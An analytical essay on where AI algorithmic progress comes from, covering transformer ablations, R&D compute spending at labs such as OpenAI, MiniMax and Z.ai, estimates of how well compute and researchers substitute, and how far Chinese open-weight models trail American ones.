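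James Betker, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, came to a similar view from his own work on architectures between 2019 and 2021. He had looked for simple tweaks that would greatly improve performance, and concluded that only a few kinds matter across model sizes. Some keep the numbers inside the network stable during training. Others give the network new ways to combine information, as attention and mixture-of-experts layers do. The largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, from moving the rescaling step, belongs to the first kind. Betker offered his view as a personal conclusion, without supporting experiments. He also suspected that researchers could still add more structures of the second kind, which would mean that the transformer needs more than small refinements.

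Compute matters here more for the size of final training runs than for the supply of chips for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention that helps a lot only at large scale may show little benefit in a small test, so a laboratory with few chips might discard it. But the transformer would probably have passed such a test. Their retro transformer was about six times ahead of the LSTM (7.9 divided by 1.33) at roughly 10^15 FLOP, which a single GPU could perform in minutes even in 2017. The comparison benefits from hindsight, since Gundlach and colleagues already knew how to train a small transformer well.

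More compute may also partly replace talent by reducing the skill needed to recognise a good invention. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* presents a thought experiment in which nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. At today's budgets, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for a well-built one, so researchers could hardly miss the improvement.

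FLOP efficiency also doesn't capture everything refinements do. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the changes they tested mainly make training more stable and reliable. If very large transformers could not be trained without such changes, some of the 352 in the table is due to them. An ablation on a model with 3.6 million weights can't measure that contribution, because small models rarely fail in the ways large ones do.

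### The extrapolation and the choice of LSTM

The total gain of 3,360 is the largest number in the reconstruction and the least secure. Epoch AI discussed an earlier version of the paper, which extended the curves to 10^23 FLOP, and called this "heroically extrapolating" because it went five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the slopes. The exponents of the transformer and the LSTM differ by only 0.026. When they made this gap a quarter larger or smaller but held the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the slope without holding any measured point fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the ranking of the inventions is much more reliable than the total.

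A better LSTM would narrow the gap with the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM with a single layer, after finding that a second layer made it worse at every size they tried. They also removed dropout, and this lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But they left out later variants of the LSTM, and they concede that a thorough search for good settings at every size might have improved its scaling. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time on LSTMs. Better settings can change such comparisons, as they did for the optimizer SGD, which had long seemed unsuitable for transformers until others found settings that closed most of its performance gap.

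The length of the texts could bias the result in either direction. All the models trained on sequences of 128 tokens, far shorter than those in current use. Ho and colleagues point out that longer texts tend to favour transformers, so the experiment may understate the transformer's lead. But the LSTM learned from stretches of only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning connections between tokens further apart.

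The figure for other changes may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts layers give a constant gain of a factor of 2. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. With a gain of 7, the total would rise to about 12,000 and the first row's share would fall from 72% to 62%. The transformer would remain the largest single item, but improvements made within it would contribute considerably more.

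### Data and post-training

None of these estimates measures the effect of better training data separately. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that growth in compute does not explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by training models with many combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text collection gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

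Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is again less than the product of the two separate gains, 44. They caution that small models benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones do, that they tuned few settings, and that much of the work on models served to make larger training runs possible. Even so, the 3.7 is a useful second measurement of refinement, because all of the recipes were for transformers. It is higher than Gundlach and colleagues' 1.33, partly because it covers more changes and more years. Work on data also resembles refinement, because people share, filter and combine collections that others have built. Counting it would make refinement much more important than the reconstruction suggests.

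None of these figures include post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a system that reasons step by step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in the original training compute. Forethought thinks that such methods probably also work better at larger scales, but found no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI adds that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, so larger budgets alone can't explain the improvement.

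Laboratories may have unpublished refinements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements, many worth a factor of about 1.2, some about 2 and a few about 10, and guessed that together they amounted to a factor of about 4 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which quotes him, objects that this rate would amount to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. It suggests that he also counts better data, and software work that only keeps larger clusters as efficient as smaller ones. It guesses that improvements to the learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, amount to a factor of less than 10, but its author has never trained a language model. Amodei is much closer to the evidence, but outsiders can't check his figure.

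### Whether another transformer is within reach

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend more on fundamentally new architectures than on refinements. Their evidence is essentially one jump between 2012 and 2023, which can't show how often such jumps occur or whether chips, people or shared work would bring the next one sooner.

Forethought describes two ways to interpret past progress. If the best inventions so far needed growing compute budgets, then research with a fixed amount of compute should progress more slowly than earlier estimates implied. But if each new level of compute makes different inventions worthwhile, past gains don't reliably predict future ones, and the next level could bring larger or smaller gains than the last.

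Even if a new architecture produced most of the past gains, it could still be true that only refinement remains. Developers have already switched from LSTMs to transformers and can't gain from that switch again. Further gains must come from larger budgets, better data, changes within the transformer, or a successor that nobody has yet shown to be better at scale. The lack of such a successor since 2017 may mean that the transformer is close to the best design, or that researchers have tested the alternatives too little, on chips and software that favour the transformer.

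## Experiments and researchers at frontier laboratories: can one replace the other?

Researchers have to test their ideas whether they want to replace the transformer or refine it, and frontier laboratories spend much more on tests and other preparatory work than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% of that going to final training runs.

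### How companies spend their research compute

The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts actual research spending for 2024 at $2 billion. It added this to the $3 billion for training because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research. The documents also used projections for the last quarter of 2024.

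Epoch had to reconstruct the cost of the final runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, by far the most expensive, it assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of these ranges gives roughly $390 million, out of an estimated $500 million for all the final runs.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the estimate to two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. To find the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted the compute behind each released model into dollars:

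cost = FLOP / (peak speed of the chip × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, running at a quarter of that speed, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
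|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works elsewhere, but three companies are too few to test this.

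The remaining 77% to 90% includes spending on testing ideas, but also on generating training text with existing models and on training models that the companies never released. Research probably accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips used for research spend more time idle between experiments or on jobs that fail.

### Why a large bill isn't proof

A company that spends billions on experiments may still gain more from hiring. If it has chosen its mix of compute and staff well, each input's share of research spending shows how much a little more of that input would help, as explained earlier. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of research spending at frontier laboratories, with a central value of 67%. On that estimate, 1% more compute adds about 0.67% to research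 effort and 1% more staff adds about 0.33%, so compute would limit research more than staff does, but not overwhelmingly.

Budget shares also don't show how larger changes in compute or staff would affect research. Suppose two laboratories both spend two thirds of their research budget on compute, but σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5 in one and 2 in the other. If both get a hundred times as many researchers and no new chips, the CES formula gives the first 1.5 times its former research effort and the second 16 times. Telling the two apart requires observing how they change their mix of chips and researchers when prices change.

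### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu examined whether compute can replace researchers using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by buying far more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it will keep the ratio about the same, and compute's share of its budget will fall.

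Their regression compares the logarithm of research compute per employee with the logarithm of the ratio of the average wage to the price of compute. The slope is σ. They also allowed each company its own starting level, so the result depends on changes within companies rather than permanent differences between them.

The slope was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. When the wage doubles relative to the price of compute, a company with this elasticity of substitution uses about six times as much compute per employee, so its spending on compute triples relative to its wage bill.

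In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. They measured this number as research compute divided by training compute. If a laboratory's training runs use ten times as much compute, an experiment of the same relative size also needs ten times as much. In the regression, the new measure amounts to adding training compute as a second explanatory variable.

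The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the standard error was 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, experiments and researchers are perfect complements, and extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. In both versions, wages took up a shrinking share of spending. Raw compute became cheaper, so its growing share looks like companies buying more because the price fell. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If the price of compute halves while training runs grow tenfold, each experiment costs five times as much. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something whose price is rising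 presumably can't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different samples and methods:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only wage changes that follow local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

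The raw compute version gives a σ of 0.89, which is below 1, so changing how they calculated prices was enough to turn strong substitutes into weak complements. That is a bigger difference than they suggest when they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.65, so it can't be distinguished from 1 either.

Other parts of the data are also rough. The employee counts include sales and office staff, some wages come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using.

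### The one-third assumption

The most doubtful figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu call the coarsest of their variables. For every company and year, they set it at one third of the compute used to train that year's notable models, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024.

If OpenAI spent $500 million on final runs and $4.5 billion on the rest, as Epoch's figures suggest, the ratio of research to final training is nine to one, 27 times the assumed value. The two ratios can be reconciled if most of what OpenAI called training was preparatory work. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from OpenAI's accounts but applied it to a list that covers only the models themselves. Denain and Wu's percentages imply ratios of about seven to one for Z.ai and about three and a half to one for MiniMax.

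An error of this size would do little harm if it were constant. Multiplying every value of research compute by 27 adds the same amount to every logarithm, which moves the line up without changing its slope. Differences between companies also do little harm, because each company has its own starting level.

If the ratio of research to training compute changed over time, the estimate of σ is biased. Suppose the wage rose tenfold relative to the price of compute. With a slope of 2.58, estimated compute per employee rose about 380-fold. But if the ratio fell tenfold over the same period, research compute per employee rose only about 38-fold, and σ is really 1.58. If the ratio rose instead, σ is higher than 2.58. Epoch's estimates cover only one year per company, so they can't be used to tell whether the ratio changed.

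OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham and colleagues). This growth came after the period covered by Whitfill and Wu's data, but it makes a fixed ratio hard to defend for future estimates.

The assumption is a bigger problem in the second version, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu concede that the estimate from this version "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

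The equation's dependent variable is research compute per employee, where research compute is training compute divided by three. Training compute is also an explanatory variable, so it appears on both sides and cancels out. The estimate therefore measures only how the number of employees varied with prices in years with similar training compute. An estimate of −0.10 means that when the wage rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies had about 0.1% more employees. This is almost no evidence about whether a good researcher can make up for a missing experiment.

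This also weakens Whitfill and Wu's main reason for doubting the raw compute version. They argue that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the slope, yet the slope fell from 2.58 to about zero. But the added variable duplicates part of what the regression is supposed to explain, so the slope would probably have changed even if the raw compute version were correct.

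In their 2026 paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive, which seems right. The true σ may lie outside the range of the two estimates, and the estimates can't support a claim that laboratories are short of either chips or people. A better estimate would need actual figures for research compute over several years.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

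Without such figures, most of the debate rests on arguments about how research works. Tom Davidson argued against a hard compute limit in Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks. He was responding to researchers at Epoch, who had cited a σ estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing. With equal weights for chips and people, that value would cap AI research at about six times its present speed, however many researchers joined.

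Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible, and even one below 30 doubtful, because abundant researchers could get more from the same chips. They could stop failing experiments early, improve every part of the software, choose and design experiments better, and run more of their tests on small models. A washing machine factory has no real equivalent of a small experiment, so he expects manufacturing estimates to exaggerate the limit. Those estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

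He also argues that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If researchers make training twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. The growth in compute since AlexNet, discussed earlier, supports the same conclusion because it left neither chips nor researchers nearly useless.

Economists also tend to find a higher σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Laboratories could likewise switch to the kinds of research that need the fewest chips, such as building better software around a finished model. If one of these kinds of research worked very well, a shortage of chips for the other kinds would matter less.

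Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that a shortage of chips would slow an acceleration only in its late stages. He puts the chance that AI systems could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

Davidson's figures depend on weighting compute and people equally. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's spending estimate suggests, the cap at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6. He would then have to reject the lower end of his range, since he considers a cap below 10 implausible.

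### Whether small experiments are enough

Sceptics can accept that better algorithms let experiments use less compute and still argue that compute limits progress. They think progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. More efficient training doesn't increase that number, since it only makes each experiment's model better.

Davidson replies that researchers may be able to draw conclusions from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen a lot over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

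This also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number stayed constant. If laboratories managed with fewer near-frontier experiments per researcher as these experiments became more expensive, then experiments and researchers are easier to substitute for each other than the second regression suggests.

But steady progress is weaker evidence than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with the LSTM showed that a single invention whose benefits grow with scale can keep the usual measures rising as compute budgets grow, even if researchers are finding new methods more slowly. Epoch AI also treats such inventions as a compute bottleneck for automated research.

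Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, considers it a key question whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. A laboratory that could only run GPT-2-sized experiments could therefore have rejected it. Many published ideas look promising on small models but fail on large ones, though the transformer and mixture-of-experts layers have kept working through enormous increases in scale.

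The claim about refinement depends on the kind of improvement. The refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every scale, so a laboratory short of chips could find them almost as easily as a better-equipped one. It would have much more trouble checking whether a combination of refinements stays stable in a very large run.

### A company with slow researchers

One way to think about the effect of researchers is to imagine taking them away. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online essay from 2025, compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

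| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | the median at a frontier company | the usual mix at a frontier company | the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

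The different working times represent different speeds of thought. SlowCorp's week is equivalent to a year in which everyone thinks about 50 times more slowly, and AutomatedCorp's 50 years are equivalent to a year in which everyone thinks 50 times faster. Readers are meant to ignore practical complications, such as training runs that take longer than a week.

The essay guesses that NormalCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. If so, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, since the increase in labour is at least as large. The essay's best guess is 20 times. People who expect a hard compute limit therefore have to explain why adding researchers would speed up progress much less than losing them would slow it down.

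One possible explanation follows from the CES formula. If a farm has the right amount of water for its land, losing most of the water ruins the harvest, while adding much more helps little. With equal weights and a σ of 0.2, cutting the workforce to a tenth makes research 8.4 times slower, while a workforce ten times as large makes it only 1.19 times faster. The thought experiment therefore can't rule out a low σ if laboratories are near such a balance today.

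The author doubts that they are, because research has worked with very different amounts of compute since AlexNet. One commenter answered that the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters, and that it did not increase with compute. The author replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, optimising training runs of about 10^25 FLOP. It would give up perhaps a factor of 1,000 in training compute, which the author equates with a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but that might be a good trade given AutomatedCorp's speed.

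Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, which nobody today would know how to use. A company that had always had so many would have automated its search for good settings and learned to finish training runs in a day. SlowCorp is held back partly because its methods suit a different mix of chips and people, and that part of its handicap is little evidence of how much extra researchers would help. AutomatedCorp would also start with unsuitable methods, but its staff would have plenty of time to change them.

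The comparison also depends on how well people can divide work. The author assumes that cutting the number of researchers to a fifth would divide output by 5^0.7, or about 3.1, but that multiplying the number by 50 would multiply output by only 50^0.3, or about 3.2. These exponents are guesses about coordination. A third commenter warned that 1,000 research groups in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. In that case, shared code and results could be worth more than extra chips or extra people.

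### Five researchers in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about a similar scenario with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models and when coding agents were still very limited. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each member of staff. The copies had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

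| Researcher | Normal progress | Time needed in the scenario | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute, so more labour would not help enormously. The estimates also varied with the period considered. The fourth researcher expected three years of progress in about four months, a speedup of 10, but a much smaller one over ten years.

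Speedups of 2 to 20 from 900 times the labour suggest strongly diminishing returns, but they don't show whether the speedup has a ceiling. With equal weights in the CES formula, a speedup of 10 implies a σ of about 0.83, and therefore a hard ceiling. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the same speedup fits a σ of 1, which means there is no ceiling. These estimates are rough because the formula treats faster thinkers and additional workers as equivalent.

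The sample was also too small and selective for the averages to mean much. The interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks, and thought the group's views best represented those of people who expect rapid progress. Still, the answers show where experienced researchers disagreed. The first researcher thought running experiments at smaller scales would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, and the third thought it could make that part ten times faster.

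They disagreed even more about organisation. The fifth researcher said a whole project would go 5% faster if companies assigned people and chips better, while the third said 10 to 100 times faster. One researcher saw large potential gains from better communication and from having fewer teams pursue work of doubtful value. There was also a warning that additional workers might create more work for each other, such as code review, and could even slow the project down.

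## Chinese laboratories working with fewer chips

Chinese laboratories are the nearest real example of research with a different mix of chips and people, which researchers in interviews can only imagine. American export controls limit the chips these laboratories can get, yet their models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. The best-known laboratories are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models). All three publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

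### The size of the gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of that year OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more.

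The gap also shows in single training runs. The scores below come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
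| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 using about one-eleventh of the training compute, though almost six months later. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models.

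The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around this partly by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. By November 2026 the Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on these rentals, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now had spare capacity.

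Chinese chips do not yet match Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, while Tom's Hardware gives 35 to 50 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Rubin, depending on the workload. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips anyway, and must rewrite software it built for Nvidia's.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than its rivals. Z.ai's Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, though his remark, as quoted by Epoch AI, doesn't mention chips. Leaders of trailing companies have a reason to blame hardware, but DeepSeek's explanation is at least specific, since one would expect a larger network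 and more text to improve factual knowledge.

### What DeepSeek did with its chips

DeepSeek's best-known savings in compute come from mixture-of-experts layers. Its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion weights, but in most layers a small routing network selects 8 of 256 sub-networks for each token, so only about 37 billion weights are used per token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active weights and D the number of tokens, puts the training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using every weight for every token would have taken 18 times as much.

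The factor of 18 overstates the saving, because a network that used all 671 billion weights for every token would also be a better model. DeepSeek's report on V2, its previous model, makes a fairer comparison, with the company's older conventional model of 67 billion weights. V2 took 172,800 GPU hours to train on each trillion tokens, 42.5% fewer than the older model's 300,600, and was also the stronger model.

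A second method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. While a transformer generates an answer, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer, for use in the attention steps. In a long conversation these lists fill the chip's memory and limit how many users it can serve at once. DeepSeek's method instead stores one short list per token and layer, and the attention step works from that compressed form. V2 needed 93.3% less memory for these lists than the older model, partly because DeepSeek also stored the numbers at lower precision, and it could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. This does little for the first stage of training, but it reduces the number of chips needed to serve users and to generate answers for later training.

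DeepSeek also trained V3 using mostly 8-bit multiplications instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Nvidia's chips of that generation can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately to keep each within the range that 8 bits can represent. In its tests, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run. Compute-equivalent gains don't include hardware-specific savings like this one.

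Low prices suggest that the savings are real. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved reliably. But prices include profit margins, and Opus is an expensive model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. American laboratories can evidently build efficient models too.

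### How many months behind

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it identified the best open model available and found the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. This standard is generous, since the open model only had to win in 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. The lag grows to six months if the open model's score must be higher.

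The estimate probably understates the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can make an open model look worse than it is.

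In CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model's lag behind American models depended on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. The lag was eight months on CAISI's set, which CAISI fixed in advance and which includes private tests. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics, close to GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs into another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

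AISI tested only cybersecurity and warns against applying the result to other abilities. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

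CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers some of those other abilities and rates the model equal overall to GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects its work on the subject, includes two later results.

| Source | Models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best open models, January to May 2026 | many benchmarks | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
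| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | five fields, some private tests | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | several fields, some private tests | 6 |
| Epoch AI | open models, September 2026 | furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

A Bloomberg Intelligence report of October 2026 found a much smaller gap. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and the best American one 83.4, a difference of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. But a percentage difference on one benchmark does not measure a lag in time, and scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. In November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American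 one on an index that had recently added harder tests for Chinese models. The article also estimates a lag of up to nine months but gives no method. The better-documented tests support a lag of four to eight months.

### Skill, or the advantage of following

Even an eight-month lag is short for a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. If capability depended on compute alone, a laboratory with a tenth of OpenAI's compute, growing at the same rate, would be about 20 months behind. Factors other than compute therefore make up for more than half of that lag.

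Talent is one possible explanation for what Chinese laboratories achieve with fewer chips. Scarcity may even help, because a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. Epoch AI suggests that this pushes laboratories with less compute towards bolder methods. The table of training runs offers some support, since Alibaba's Qwen3 scored five points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although the two came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same compute. But the margins of error overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

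The other possible explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. Suppose a leader tests ten ideas that each take the same resources, and one works. A competitor that learns which one can skip the other nine, even if it has to work out the details itself. Epoch AI gives an example from biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and within seven months a small academic team had built a rival from a rough description of it. The rival scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute.

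Epoch AI doubts that copying explains much of the short lag, because leaders can copy too, especially from laboratories that publish their work. Chinese companies also still spend far more on experiments and other preparation than on final runs, as the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai showed. Both points are fair, but the first is weaker if, as Epoch AI also argues, most of the important inventions came from companies with a lot of compute, because followers then have more to copy than leaders do.

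A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing of the three explanations, and guesses that it cuts the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

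Distillation preserves more ability on some tests than on others. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the answers of its reasoning model R1, the smaller model scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions it scored 49.1%, against R1's 71.5%. A laboratory that relies on distillation could therefore look nearly level on some public benchmarks and well behind on broader tests, much as V4 Pro did.

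If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, Moonshot could have gained a factor of roughly 1.6 out of the 11 just by keeping pace with the field in the almost six months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. That leaves a factor of about 7. Distillation could explain most of it if it was worth a factor of "several", and so could unusually good research. The estimates of compute are too rough to show how much each contributed.

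These companies are short of people as well as chips, which is a further difficulty for the case for talent. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025 and struggles to attract researchers who work in the United States. If DeepSeek has a tenth of Anthropic's compute, it has twice as much per employee. This comparison is rough because headcounts include people who do no research, but it means the short lag can't simply be explained by many researchers making up for missing chips. Qian adds that the shortage of compute leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas, so more talent might not be fully used.

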